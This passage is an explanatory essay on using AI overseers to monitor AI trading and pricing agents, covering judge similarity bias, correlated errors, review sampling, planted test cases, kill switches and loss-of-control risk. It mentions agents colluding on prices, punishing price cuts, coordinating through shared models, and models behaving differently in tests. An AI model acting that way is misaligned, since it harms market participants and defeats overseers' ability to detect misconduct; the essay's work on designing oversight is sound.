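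Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each answer. They then had nine language models grade free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

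In one case, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges also favoured models from other developers that made similar mistakes to their own, so using an overseer from a different company is not enough to remove this bias.

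Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. If the trend has continued, the pool of independent overseers is shrinking as authorities begin to rely on them. However, the results are correlations from exam questions, the models are now old, and the study did not test judgments of misconduct.

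Newer evidence is mixed on whether different models make the same errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Unexpected events may explain part of that correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. In their own auctions, Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between different models' bids after removing what public facts could explain. How much an overseer shares an agent's errors therefore probably depends on the task, so an authority would have to measure it on cases of market misconduct.

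An overseer that makes different errors from the system it watches may be worth having even if it is weaker. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5%, although the smaller models scored only 79%. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models had differed most. This was training rather than monitoring, but it shows that a weaker model can contain information that a stronger one lacks. For order data, an authority can go further and use a conventional classifier, which outperformed the language models in tests by Luo and colleagues and is unlikely to interpret the data in the same way.

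### Who checks the overseer

Rathi wants accountability for regulated activities to remain clear, with "the right human oversight". In his June speech, he does not specify how many of an AI's decisions people should check. That number depends on which kind of error they are looking for.

Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms, which staff see. In the earlier example, a market has a million order sequences a day, 50 of them spoofing. If an overseer caught 45 of the 50 and staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen sequences that it had passed, they would have a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five it missed. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 450,000, which would defeat the purpose of having an overseer.

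A better sample would concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose four of the five missed sequences are among the 10,000 that came closest to triggering an alarm. A random 1,000 of those would include at least one missed sequence on 34% of days, and the chance of including at least one over five days would be 88%. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would still occupy about 21 analysts. Some of the sample should also come from cases the overseer considered entirely normal, since an overseer with a blind spot would consider some misconduct normal.

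Staff can also test an overseer with cases whose answers they already know. They could add 300 recorded or simulated examples of manipulation to the overseer's data, without placing any orders in the real market. If it caught 270, its recall on such cases would probably be between 86% and 93%. This test is precise and inexpensive, but it covers only the kinds of manipulation that somebody thought to include. Staff still need random and targeted reviews to find other kinds.

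The reviewers also need some independence. A person who reads the AI's summary first may agree with it by default, especially after seeing hundreds of sensible verdicts. For part of the sample, staff should see the original records and reach their own decision before they see the overseer's. In the speech *Composing the future*, the FCA's director of market oversight called human expertise and judgment essential (Holland, 2025). Staff who only approve an AI's conclusions would have little chance to develop either.

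Responsibility for mistakes is harder to settle. If the FCA keeps to its plan, a specialist will decide whether suspected AI manipulation is real and can answer for a wrong accusation. But no specialist will see a case that the AI never passes on, so somebody has to be answerable for the alarm threshold, the choice of model and the rules under which the AI may close a case. The FCA would also need to keep the model version and everything the model read, or nobody could later establish why it missed a case.

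An overseer's mistakes matter more if it can intervene automatically. Breeden suggested that markets might need "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. A mistaken halt could harm traders who had done nothing wrong. A switch that waited for a committee's approval would act too late, so people would have to agree in advance on what triggers it and review each use afterwards. Breeden concluded more generally that agents may require "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks", but did not say what these should contain.

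### What markets can teach about oversight elsewhere

The optimistic view is that markets are an unusually good place to learn how to supervise AI, because researchers can measure whether an overseer is right. In the standard pricing game, they know the competitive price, so they don't have to rely on another model's opinion. They can also copy the market and force a price cut to see whether an agent punishes it. Few other tasks are this easy to check. Someone supervising an AI that writes legal advice or designs experiments may have no correct answer to compare with and no way to rerun the events that followed.

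A weak overseer also gets many chances to detect misconduct in a market. Suppose that a monitor flags a colluding agent in 30% of periods and an honest one in 10%, so a single flag is weak evidence. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires at least ten flags in 50 periods would catch 96% of the colluding agents and only 2.5% of the honest ones. Errors in successive periods are rarely fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Still, a monitor that misses a cartel one month may catch it the next, and the authority can often recover some of the damage through fines.

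This lets researchers run the experiment that Engels and colleagues call for, with more realistic games than Mafia. They could pair pricing agents with overseers of different strengths, including some built on the same model, and record how recall falls as the gap in ability or the overlap in errors grows. Breeden says the Bank of England's simulations of herding, a joint project with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, could also test safeguards.

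Sceptics can reply that most of these advantages exist only in simulated markets. A real authority seldom knows firms' costs, so it seldom knows the competitive price either. An agent may also act differently in a copy of a market than in the real one. Breeden raised this possibility herself, citing evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

Repetition can also work against the overseer. Engels and colleagues consider a series of occasions on which a single failure of oversight would mean a permanent loss of control. If each occasion carries a risk $p$, the number of occasions after which control is as likely lost as kept is

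$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A monitor with a 1% risk of failure on each independent occasion is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 occasions. That would be excellent for finding cartels but dangerously poor for preventing an irreversible event. Success rates from markets therefore do not apply to settings where a single failure could be irreversible, however carefully researchers measure them. The methods transfer better: planting known cases, comparing the errors of overseer and agent, and testing an overseer against agents stronger than itself.

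Xu and colleagues show that checking one bidder at a time can miss coordination that comparing bidders reveals. This lesson about groups of agents does not require a benchmark and probably applies the most widely. The researchers also argue that a regret audit lenient enough to pass honest firms with somewhat erratic bids would miss this kind of dependence. That argument relies partly on simulations, and on the assumption that the erratic part of honest bids is noise.

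Every bidder in such a market may have followed the rules. Xu and colleagues point out that the firms may not know that their agents are linked, and that the company supplying a shared model could be the one that gains. Herding by trading agents, which also worries Breeden, is a similar danger. Overseers that each watched one agent would find nothing wrong in either case, even if they were highly capable, fully independent and regularly checked. So at least one overseer has to see many agents' records together. The same is true outside markets when a developer tests one copy of a model and then deploys thousands that will receive the same news at the same time.
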